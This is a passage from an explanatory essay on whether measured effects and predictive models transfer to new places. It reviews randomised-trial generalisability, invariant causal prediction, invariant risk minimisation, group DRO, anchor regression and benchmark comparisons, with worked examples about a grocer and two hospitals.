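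Despite these errors, Allcott found that trials from other places gave better estimates than a non-randomised comparison in the same place. In this case, confounding caused larger errors than the move to a new place did.

### Loans in seven countries

Rachael Meager's *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015) uses a hierarchical model to combine seven randomised trials of microcredit, the practice of making small loans to poor people. Access to loans probably had a small positive effect, but she could not rule out a negative one. If she had assumed that all seven trials measured the same effect, she would have found a misleading "statistically significant" average for two of her six outcomes. That assumption sets τ, the spread of true effects across trials, to zero, so it ignores real differences between countries and makes the average look too certain.

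Almost all the variation between the trials came from the 27% of households that had already run a business before the loans became available. For the other 73%, the effects differed little between places. An official planning a new scheme would therefore want to know how many households run businesses, but that might not be enough. Suppose 27% of households run businesses in each of two countries, and a loan raises their monthly profits by $10 in the first country and $50 in the second, but does nothing for anyone else. The average effects are then $2.70 and $13.50. Reweighting by business ownership would not reduce this gap, because ownership is equally common in both countries. The official would need to know why business owners benefited more in one country, and seven trials leave many possible explanations.

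### Can the visible differences reveal the size of the hidden ones?

Psychologists have also repeated experiments in many laboratories, using the same instructions and measurements. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed two such projects, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they predicted the second site's result using the full results from the first site but only the participants' characteristics from the second. These characteristics included age, gender, education, income and political views.

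The adjusted intervals should have contained the second site's result 95% of the time if the sites differed only by chance and in these characteristics, but they contained it less often. Sometimes they did worse than intervals that ignored all differences between sites, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the second site's result.

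This test measures how often the intervals succeed, not how much of the gap reweighting removes. On the size of that reduction, Jin and colleagues cite a 2023 study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. They also cite a more favourable 2016 study, in which adjustment gave the right answer on average across sites. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so this result may not reassure someone deciding about one site.

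Jin and colleagues then tried a different use for the measured characteristics. Instead of assuming that these explain the whole difference between two sites, they used them to estimate how large the unexplained part might be. They measured the visible difference as

visible shift = √[average of (difference in means)² / variance]

where the average is over the measured characteristics. If two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in age and 0.1 in income, the visible shift is √[(0.09 + 0.01)/2], or about 0.22. They measured the unexplained difference in the effect on a comparable scale, by dividing it by the standard deviation of the part of individual results that the characteristics do not explain.

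Most of the time, the hidden shift was smaller than the visible one. It also tended to be larger where the visible shift was larger, as in comparisons between American and foreign sites. Some of this link may come from sampling error, which makes small sites look more different in both respects. When Jin and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for a hidden shift as large as the visible one, the intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were still much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst possible hidden shift.

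Their explanation is that the sites differed in many small and unrelated ways. If such differences affect measured and unmeasured characteristics alike, the measured characteristics act as a sample of all characteristics. This is plausible for laboratories trying to copy one another, but much less so when one large cause selects people by a trait that nobody measured, as the factory closure did in Blank's town. If the Friday households had the same average age and income as the sausage-eaters, the shift in measured characteristics would have been close to zero even though the elasticity fell from 1.3 to 0.8. Jin and colleagues give a similar warning about replacing students with middle-aged participants, and limit their conclusion to settings like these replication projects.

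In a post about her research, Vivalt reports that when the results of development programmes varied more among the people within each study, they also tended to vary more between studies, with a correlation of 0.54. This fits the idea that the mix of causes can change more in a varied population. But the link was much noisier for any single study, so a researcher with one trial could not use it to judge how well her result would hold elsewhere.

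### Which effects carry over

The largest of these comparisons, Vivalt (2020), found large differences between the effects of development programmes. The published article covers 635 papers on 20 types of programme, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter on the design of trials. If someone used one study to predict whether a similar programme elsewhere would have a positive or negative effect, the median chance of being right was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A prediction of the effect's size would typically be wrong by 249%.

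Those figures exaggerate how much the mix of causes matters, because the programmes differed from one another more than Opower's letters did, and not every study was randomised. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt adjusted for the number of participants, which suggests that delivery mattered. A low chance of predicting the direction of a programme's effect can also mean that its average effect is close to zero. If the mean effect μ is twice τ, about 98% of places have an effect in the same direction as the mean. If μ is half of τ, about 69% do. If μ is zero, half of places have effects in each direction, however small τ is.

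Selective publication can also create apparent differences between places. *Generalisability* describes how the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of "nudges", small changes to how people receive information or choices. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American "nudge units" working for or within government. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results. Vivalt thought this kind of bias was unlikely to explain the variation in her own data.

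Some types of programme had much more predictable effects than others. In Vivalt's 2019 analysis, the chance of correctly predicting the direction of an effect was at least 90% for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microcredit and financial education, it was only slightly above 50%. Effects generally varied less for programmes that required people to do something in return, and possibly for health programmes, though the evidence for those was weaker.

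One possible reason is that fewer hidden causes come between the treatment and the outcome. A bed net blocks mosquitoes in any village where people sleep under it, but a loan can raise profits only if the borrower has a good use for the money, customers who can pay and no emergency that uses it up. Vivalt did not test this explanation, but she did check whether known characteristics of the studies could explain the differences. For the effect of deworming on children's weight, the characteristic that explained the most reduced the unexplained variance by about two-thirds. But there were only nine studies, and the best of several candidates will often fit nine results well by luck.

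This evidence supports Robbins's doubt that exact figures will hold elsewhere. Effects differed fivefold even when the letters were almost identical, and large samples with detailed household records were not enough to predict the later results. The evidence does not support his stronger claim that we have no reason to presume a measured effect will hold elsewhere. All 111 Opower estimates were in the same direction, and Vivalt's results for bed nets give an official good reason to expect fewer cases of malaria in a new district. None of these trials measured the elasticity of demand for herrings, so they cannot show whether Blank's result would generalize more like the results for bed nets or those for microcredit.

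Egami and Hartman (2022), in *Elements of External Validity*, point out that predicting the direction of an effect in a new place requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. The direction is enough for some decisions but not for others. If a year of letters cost the same as the value of a 1% saving in electricity, the average programme would pay for itself. But with μ = 1.31 and τ = 0.41, about 22% of places would save less than 1%. A company in one of those places would lose money even if the letters reduced electricity use.

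## Can comparing environments reveal what stays fixed?

The Opower trials measured how much one effect varies between places. Machine learning researchers have tried to use this kind of variation. They reason that a relation has a better chance of holding in the next environment if it stays the same in several environments that differ in other ways. Keynes gave Tinbergen similar advice in 1939, but a computer can now test thousands of candidate relations and discard the ones that fail.

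### Storkey's catalogue and independent mechanisms

In 2009 the computer scientist Amos Storkey catalogued the ways training data can differ from the data a model is later used on. Besides covariate shift and label shift, he described "source component shift", in which the data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the proportions of the sources change. In Blank's town, for example, the sources are the Friday households and the sausage-eaters. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) notes that Storkey also covered data sets that differ in the value of a confounder.

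Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each value of the cause occurs. If either the process or these frequencies change, there is no reason to expect the other to change. For example, the machinery that cells use to cut and rejoin genetic messages has probably stayed much the same through evolution, although the messages differ between species. A model of the machinery learned from one species may therefore work for another.

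Under this principle of independent mechanisms, the direction of causation matters. If the input causes the outcome, P(Y | X) describes the mechanism and should survive a change in the inputs. But machine learning models often predict a cause from its effect, as when a model looks at a handwritten image and infers which digit the writer intended. In that case P(X | Y) describes the mechanism, while P(Y | X) also depends on how common each digit is. A model trained on price labels, where 9 is very common, might read too many unclear marks as 9s when used on postcodes. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning P(X | Y) first and then applying Bayes's rule with the new frequencies.

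However, the grocer cannot rely on this principle, because Schölkopf and colleagues count the whole distribution P(effect | cause), including the mix of unobserved causes, as part of the mechanism. They recognise that this mix can change by itself, and suggest fitting one function to both data sets while letting the noise differ between them. But this requires outcomes from the new environment. They also assume that the unobserved causes of the input are independent of those of the outcome, which rules out a hidden confounder.

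Comparing environments also reveals little if everything differs between them. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) therefore adds the assumption that mechanisms change only occasionally from one environment to another.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into an algorithm. The analyst needs data on the same inputs and outcome from at least two environments, and chooses an error rate α, such as 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

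1. List every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome given those inputs has the same distribution in every environment, and reject the set if the test fails at level α.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every set that passed.

The faster of the test's two versions fits one line to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same average and spread in each environment.

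Suppose the season has no effect on tuna sales. The grocer has records of prices, sales and the number of carrier bags her customers used, and her second shop charges different prices and makes customers pay for bags. The empty set fails because average sales differ between the shops. Any set that includes bags fails because the bag charge has changed the relation between bags and sales. Only the set containing price alone passes, so the algorithm reports price as a cause.

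Often many sets of predictors pass. Peters and colleagues applied the method to 4,739 American pupils, using 13 attributes to predict who would get a degree. Their two environments were pupils living within 10 miles of a four-year college and those living further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed. Only two attributes, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree, had an effect clearly different from zero in all of them.

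The guarantee is simple to state. If S* is a set of inputs for which the invariance truly holds, and Ŝ is the set the algorithm reports, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

This is because S* itself passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the inputs common to every passing set all belong to S*. So with α at 5%, the algorithm returns a false cause at most 5% of the time, however many sets it tries. S* can be the full set of direct causes, provided that the environments do not affect the outcome directly and no hidden confounder links the outcome to those causes.

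The method can meet its guarantee without finding any causes. With only one environment, the empty set always satisfies the invariance, so the method should select no causes. Additional environments can only help, because they provide more chances to reject false sets. In simulations of 100 settings, the method kept its false selection rate to 5%, while the rates of the alternatives reached 40% or more. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, and another method, LiNGAM, was the best in 54.

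Peters and colleagues also tested the method on yeast. Their data contained the activity levels of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal and altered yeast as two environments, and checked each predicted cause against a deletion held out from the algorithm's data. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the predicted cause pushed the activity of the gene it was supposed to affect into the top or bottom 1% of that gene's normal range. At a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of genes tested, the algorithm identified eight pairs of cause and affected gene, and six were correct. Random guesses would have been correct 9.2% of the time, and the top eight pairs from each rival method included one or two correct predictions.

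This is good evidence that the comparison can find real causes, though it rests on only eight predictions. When the researchers accepted models that fitted the data less well, the algorithm returned 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. It also missed almost all of the real effects, since a rate of 9.2% among about nine million pairs implies hundreds of thousands of them, many indirect.

### Invariant risk minimisation

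Choosing among inputs makes sense when they are genes or prices, but not when they are pixels, because no single pixel causes a photograph to show a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are in pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the model learns to recognise landscapes and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow, but ordinary training loses this information by pooling the photographs.

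Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a predictor w that uses those features:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment e

Here R_e is the average error in environment e. With squared errors, the condition requires the average outcome at any value of the features to be the same in every environment. A model that used the landscape would break this condition, because a green landscape is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other.

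This is hard to compute, since checking the condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The penalty is zero in an environment if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error there. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

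In their main example, X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂:

X₁ has variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and X₁ a weight of 0.09 and 0.05. This regression relies mostly on X₂, which is a consequence of the outcome, so it would fail badly if something else began to influence X₂. A regression on X₁ alone has a slope of 1 in both environments, and it is the only regression on these inputs whose coefficients do not change.

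Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ here because the unobserved part of Y varies more in one environment than in the other. IRM accepts X₁ because it compares only averages. So IRM can tolerate some changes in the mix of unobserved causes, as long as the average outcome at each value of the features stays the same.

### Preparing for the worst case

Two other methods prepare for a range of possible changes instead of looking for a relation that never changes. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into labelled groups and minimises the error in whichever group has the highest:

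minimise max_g R_g(f)

If a new environment contains the same groups in proportions p_g, its average error is Σ_g p_g R_g(f), which cannot exceed the highest group error. The method therefore guards against any change in the proportions of the labelled groups.

The grocer's 80-cent weeks average 220 cans in Lent and 120 otherwise. If she labels each week in her ledger as Lent or not, group DRO predicts 170 for an 80-cent week, which is wrong by 50 in either season. Her old average of 160 does slightly better on average while Lent makes up 40% of these weeks, but it is wrong by 60 in a shop where every 80-cent week falls in Lent. She needs the labels only for training, so the supplier could use the prediction without knowing the date.

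The protection does not extend to causes she has not labelled. Suppose a rival's discounts also reduce sales in some ordinary weeks. If those weeks become more common, the error within the "ordinary" group can rise above any level seen in the training data, and the bound no longer holds.

A further difficulty is that large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, which leaves no error in any group for the method to reduce (Sagawa et al., 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). Sagawa et al. considerably improved accuracy on the worst-performing group only when they also limited how closely the networks fit the training data, for instance by stopping training early.

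Anchor regression, which Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, reviews, guards against shifts in averages. An anchor A is a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the country or period the data came from. If r = Y − bX is the prediction error of a line with slope b, the method chooses b to minimise

E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ × E[(E[r | A])²]

The second term measures how much the average error differs between values of the anchor. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ gives slopes whose average error depends less on the anchor. In a linear model, this sum provably equals the highest error that can occur if the averages shift in the same directions as in the old data, but up to √γ times as far. This holds even if the anchor directly affects the outcome and the hidden confounders.

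In the drug example, the dose X = U + N depends on severity U and the doctor's readiness to prescribe N, and the improvement is Y = X − 3U. Suppose the variance of severity is 0.25 in each of two equally large hospitals, but patients are half a unit sicker than the overall average in one and half a unit healthier in the other. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives a slope of 0, while anchor regression with γ = 16 gives −1.43. In a new hospital whose patients are two units sicker than average, four times as far from the average as in either old hospital, the mean squared error is 18 for ordinary regression and 7.3 for anchor regression. Across the two old hospitals, it is 3 for ordinary regression and 6.1 for anchor regression. An insurer who expects new hospitals to resemble the old ones would therefore predict better with ordinary regression.

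### Back to the two hospitals

In the earlier version of this example, the hospitals differed only in the variance of severity, which was 0.25 in the first and 1 in the second. The fitted slopes were 0.4 and −0.5. That version is a fair test of whether the methods work when only the mix changes.

Invariant causal prediction has only two sets to test, the dose alone and the empty set. It rejects the dose because the slopes differ. It rejects the empty set because the variance of improvement is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 in the first hospital and 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 in the second. It therefore identifies no cause, although the drug works equally well in both hospitals. Bühlmann describes the same outcome for environments that act directly on Y, and regards it as conservative. The outcome is at least a useful warning that something unmeasured has changed. With too few patients, however, the tests might miss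 the differences and accept a set they should reject.

IRM can use the dose in a linear model only if the same line fits best in both hospitals, but the best slope is 0.4 in one and −0.5 in the other. The only linear representation that passes this test discards the dose, so IRM predicts the same average improvement for everybody. A nonlinear representation could also pass by grouping doses whose average outcomes happen to agree in these two hospitals, but there would be no reason to expect them to agree in a third.

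Anchor regression gives the ordinary pooled slope of −0.15 for any positive γ, because the averages are the same in both hospitals and so its second term is zero for every slope. Group DRO, with the hospitals as groups, gives the second hospital's own slope of −0.5, because that hospital has the higher error at almost any slope.

Suppose a third hospital then opens where the variance of severity is 4. The mean squared errors are:

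| Method | Slope | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 2.3 | 9 | 36 |
| IRM | 0 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Pooled regression and anchor regression | −0.15 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Group DRO | −0.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Slope with equal errors everywhere | −2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Best line for that hospital | 0.4, −0.5 or −1.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

Group DRO's guarantee holds for any merger of the first two hospitals, where the error cannot exceed 4.5. The third hospital is not a mixture of those two, and the error there is 11.3. If the hospitals had recorded severity, group DRO could have used it to form groups, but severity would then no longer have been a hidden cause.

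All of these methods need something to stay fixed. Peters and colleagues write their assumption as

Y = g(X_S, ε), where ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of X_S

Here X_S is the set of causal inputs, and ε is all the unobserved causes of the outcome. In the sharper version of Robbins's argument, g stays fixed but the distribution of ε changes, which violates the assumption. In the hospitals, both parts of the assumption fail, because the unobserved part of Y is −3U, which varies more in the second hospital and is correlated with the dose in both.

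How much this matters depends on what the hidden cause does. If doctors chose doses at random, the fitted slope would be 1 in each hospital. IRM would accept this slope, but invariant causal prediction would still reject it because the error variance would be 2.25 in one hospital and 9 in the other. If the hidden cause changed the response itself, as the mix of households did in Blank's town, IRM would also fail, even without confounding.

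An invariant relation may not be causal. The slope of −2 gives the same error distribution in every environment because severity cancels out of Y + 2X, leaving 3N. Peters and colleagues describe an extension for hidden confounders that looks for a coefficient b such that Y − bX has the same distribution in every environment. Here it would give −2, and an analyst who read that as the drug's effect would wrongly think the drug was harmful. Peters and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the division into environments not depend on the hidden causes. But an analyst who can't observe those causes may find it hard to know whether a set of hospitals meets that requirement.

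Subbaswamy and colleagues reach a similar limit with causal diagrams. In their chest X-ray example, a hidden hospital department influences the style of the image. No distribution that conditions on the observed inputs is stable, and only the overall rate of pneumonia, P(Y), remains stable. They can recover more by calculating what would happen if someone set the style, which removes the department's influence on it. In the example of the two hospitals, even P(Y) changes, because severity affects the outcome directly. The causal effect of the dose stays the same, but estimating it requires an experiment or a record of severity.

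### Why IRM can miss an invariant relation

IRM has also failed on problems that do contain an invariant relation, partly because the linear version of its condition supplies only one equation per environment. With 100 inputs and two environments, there are only two equations for 100 weights, so many predictors can satisfy both.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, in a linear setting, IRM can prefer unstable features unless there are more environments than unstable features. For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that uses the stable features on almost all of the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on the small remainder. Its IRM penalty is close to zero. But if a new environment is far enough from the old ones, nearly every case resembles the remainder, so the predictor fails just as an ordinarily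 trained model would. In the cow example, the model could use the animal's shape on familiar landscapes and the background colour on all others. Training includes too few unfamiliar landscapes to expose the problem, which appears when the model is tested on beach scenes.

Pritish Kamath and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), examined the gap between the full condition and its practical version. They found that the practical version can miss the natural invariance even in very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The two hospitals show how this gap arises. If severity and the doctors' readiness to prescribe follow bell curves, the prediction

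f(x) = 0.130x − 0.0291x³

has a penalty of zero in both hospitals, apart from rounding, because scaling it up or down would not reduce the error in either. It also has slightly lower errors than a constant, 1.99 and 4.96 against 2 and 5, so IRMv1 would prefer it. But for patients whose dose is three units above average it predicts an improvement of −0.4, and their true average is 1.2 in the first hospital and −1.5 in the second. The prediction passed a test of invariance without being right about either hospital.

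Too strong a penalty causes the opposite problem, in which the model is stable because it has learned nothing. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, a 2022 attempt to repair IRM, compared several versions on small test problems. One way of training IRMv1 gave an error of 0.69 on all three classification problems, in both training and testing. That is the natural logarithm of 2, the error usually assigned to answering "50%" every time when there are two possible answers. A predictor restricted to the right features did better, with test errors between 0.24 and 0.58.

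The proposed fix requires the average prediction for each outcome, rather than the average outcome for each prediction, to stay the same across environments. This came much closer to the ideal predictor on the test problems. It would not help in the hospitals, because the slope of dose on improvement also changes there, from 0.25 to −0.2.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make better use of the environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) extrapolates beyond the training environments, which may help when they are too similar to expose an unstable feature. Other work deals with data that nobody has divided into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on the ZIN method, which uses auxiliary information about each case to learn the division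 and the invariant features together. Bühlmann warns that the guarantee of invariant causal prediction holds only if such divisions do not use consequences of the outcome. For example, a grocer who sorted her weeks by the number of carrier bags would be sorting them partly by sales.

These repairs make an invariant relation easier to find if there is one. If we added more hospitals with other spreads of severity, IRM would still produce a constant, because the best slope would be different in each hospital.

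Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang offer a newer guarantee that does allow for a hidden confounder whose distribution changes. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues assume that the confounder affects only some combinations of the inputs, and that other combinations vary for reasons unrelated to the environment. Their method needs inputs and outcomes from the old environment but only inputs from the new one. It chooses a few combinations of inputs, V, and their weights, α, to minimise

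error in the old environment + υ‖α‖² + (η/2) × ‖Vᵀ(M_new − M_old)V‖²

where M is the table of average squares and products of the inputs in each environment. The last term discourages the method from using combinations that vary differently in the new place. Suppose the hospitals also recorded hours of physiotherapy, which depend only on the timetable and help patients recover. The variance of the dose is 1.25 in the first hospital and 2 in the second, but the variance of physiotherapy is the same, so the method would base its predictions on physiotherapy.

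Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that if η is large enough, nearly all the solutions their algorithm could reach come close to avoiding the combinations of inputs that the confounder affects. The increase in error from the old environment to the new one is then nearly as small as for the best predictor that avoids them completely. This limits how much worse the predictions get, but they may have been poor to begin with if the excluded combinations carried most of the information. If the dose is the only input, there is no unaffected combination to use.

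Comparing environments can also reveal a hidden confounder. According to the principle of independent mechanisms, the distribution of doses and the relation between dose and improvement should change independently if nothing hidden links them. If they keep changing together, a common cause is a likely explanation. Reddy and Balasubramanian use this idea to measure confounding, by checking how much the distributions of two variables depend on each other as the environment changes. Two hospitals are too few for this, because two changes can easily coincide by chance.

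With many hospitals, an analyst might even discover something more useful than the existence of a confounder. In the drug example, the fitted slope always satisfies

slope = −2 + 3 / Var(X)

as long as doctors' readiness to prescribe keeps a variance of 1. The slope changes from hospital to hospital, but its relation to the spread of doses does not. For the third hospital, where the variance of the dose is 5, the formula gives −1.4, which is the best slope there, and the analyst can calculate it before seeing a single outcome. But a variance of 5 could also come from doctors who differ more from one another. If the variance of severity were 1 and that of the doctors' readiness were 4, the best slope would be 0.4, and the doses alone could not tell the analyst which hospital she was looking at.

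## Do causal models predict better on real data from new places?

We know every mechanism in the invented hospitals, so we can calculate how each method will perform in a third hospital. With real data, researchers have to train a model in some places and count its mistakes in another.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, their neural networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data than on new X-rays from the systems they had trained on.

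The networks could predict pneumonia partly from image features that have nothing to do with lungs. Hospitals use different scanners and put different markers on their images, and a network could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so recognising the hospital helped with the prediction.

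Zech and colleagues scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on images from both hospital systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking the new images from the two systems by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

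Ordinary training had worked as intended. Knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia in new images from the same two systems, just as a low price in the grocer's shop is evidence that it may be Lent. It stops helping at a third hospital with its own scanners and rate of pneumonia.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that networks which seemed to detect Covid very accurately relied on similar clues and failed at new hospitals. But image style is only one reason X-ray models transfer badly. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen and colleagues (2020) blamed differences in the labels more than differences in the images. If two hospitals have different standards for what counts as pneumonia, even a model that uses only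 the lungs in the image will make mistakes when it is moved from one to the other.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

IRM, group DRO and similar methods are meant to avoid failures like these. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a set of tests called DomainBed to check whether they do. The paper compared fourteen methods, including ERM, on seven collections of images under the same conditions. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

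Tuning matters because every method has settings, such as the weight of the penalty in IRM. A researcher who picks the setting that works best in the test environment uses information that nobody would have about a real new hospital. A new method will also look better than it should if its inventors tune it for weeks but run ERM with its default settings.

TableShift, a 2023 benchmark, contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as predicting who receives food stamps, using tables with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. The specialised methods had no consistent advantage there either. Models that were more accurate in the old environments were usually more accurate in the new one too, and accuracy fell most where the outcome had become much more or less common.

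WhyShift, another benchmark from 2023, covers five datasets from American census and traffic records. Jiashuo Liu and colleagues, who built it, distinguished accuracy lost because the inputs changed from accuracy lost because the relation between inputs and outcome changed, which is called concept shift. They found that concept shift was more common. But in several older benchmarks that divide people by demographic group, a model trained on one group did almost as well on another group as the best model for that group. A method can therefore look robust on a benchmark because the relation between inputs and outcome hardly changes there.

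The TableShift and WhyShift results are consistent, since a change in how often an outcome occurs usually changes P(Y | X) as well. But measuring a concept shift does not identify what caused it. Two states may differ in who receives food stamps because their eligibility rules differ, which is a change in a mechanism, or because their residents differ in savings that the survey did not record, which is a change in the mix of unobserved causes.

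Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that the specialised methods still often underperform on real tabular data, and that boosted trees handle the shifts better. Boosted trees are an ordinary method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

### Sixteen tasks with the inputs sorted by cause

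These benchmarks compare training methods. Another way to use causal knowledge is to train an ordinary model only on the inputs that influence the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 yes-or-no tasks, most of them from TableShift, in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

Each task tested the models on an environment that was not in their training data. For example, the models that predicted who has a high income were trained on data from other parts of the United States and tested on data from New England. The models that predicted who is unemployed were trained on people with at least a high school diploma and tested on people without one.

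Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and whether the person used to smoke. A wider "arguably causal" set added inputs such as obesity, which can contribute to diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. The full set also included consequences of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

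| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The full set predicted best on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the old environments and the new one. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last. The result in the old environments is unsurprising, because a flexible model with plenty of data can ignore inputs that don't help. The result in the new environment matters more, because the argument for causal inputs implies that the causal set should do better there than the full set.

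On seven tasks, models with only causal inputs lost significantly more accuracy in the move than models with the full set. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. If 10% of patients die in the old hospitals and 8% in the new one, a model that always predicts survival goes from 90% accuracy to 92%. Its accuracy rises because fewer patients die, even though it has learned nothing about them. On seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal inputs did little more than give everyone the same answer.

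Nastl and Hardt could identify inputs that were consequences of the outcome in five tasks. Models using only these inputs predicted no better in the old environments than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Automatic methods did not improve the causal approach's predictions. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four related methods on eight tasks, and none of them ever improved on an ordinary model with the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where they ran it, as one would expect if unmeasured causes differ between the environments. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is a result of unemployment.

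Nastl and Hardt may have put some inputs in the wrong set, so they repeated the comparison with single inputs removed or added, and with 500 random sets of inputs for each task. Another set clearly outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in the new environment rose when the skill the question tested was removed from the inputs. This result doesn't support the causal approach, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

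Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation for their results: if each environment contains the same kinds of case in different proportions, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if only the frequencies of the inputs change, but it can fail if the frequencies of outcomes among cases with the same inputs change. In the earlier epidemic example, both populations contained the same four kinds of people, but the share of people with a fever who had the illness rose from 31% to 80%, so the best guess for them changed from "healthy" to "ill".

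The suggestion does contain a useful point, which is that a concept shift can change the chance of illness a lot without changing the best guess. If the share of ill people among those with a fever had risen only from 31% to 45%, the best guess would still have been "healthy". A model trained before the shift would still make the most accurate guess, but its outdated probability would seriously mislead someone who needed it, such as an insurer setting a premium.

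### Hidden confounding as the explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute both the strength of ERM and the success of the full set to hidden confounders whose distributions differ between places. If such a confounder shifts, the relation between an outcome and its measured causes shifts too, so a method that looks for a fixed relation has little to find. Inputs that don't cause the outcome can still improve predictions if they are proxies for the hidden confounder. For example, the grocer can use her sales of hot cross buns to help predict her sales of tuna because they indicate when it is Lent, even though they don't affect tuna sales.

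To test this on real data, Reddy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on TableShift tasks, using the three sets of inputs from Nastl and Hardt. One of the five, called VREX, penalises a model if its error differs between environments. The average accuracy in the new environment was:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network (ERM) | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
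| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREX | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

The causal set came last for every method, as Nastl and Hardt would expect. The full set beat the middle set by 0.28 points with boosted trees and by 1.93 with IRM, but lost to it with the neural network, group DRO and VREX.

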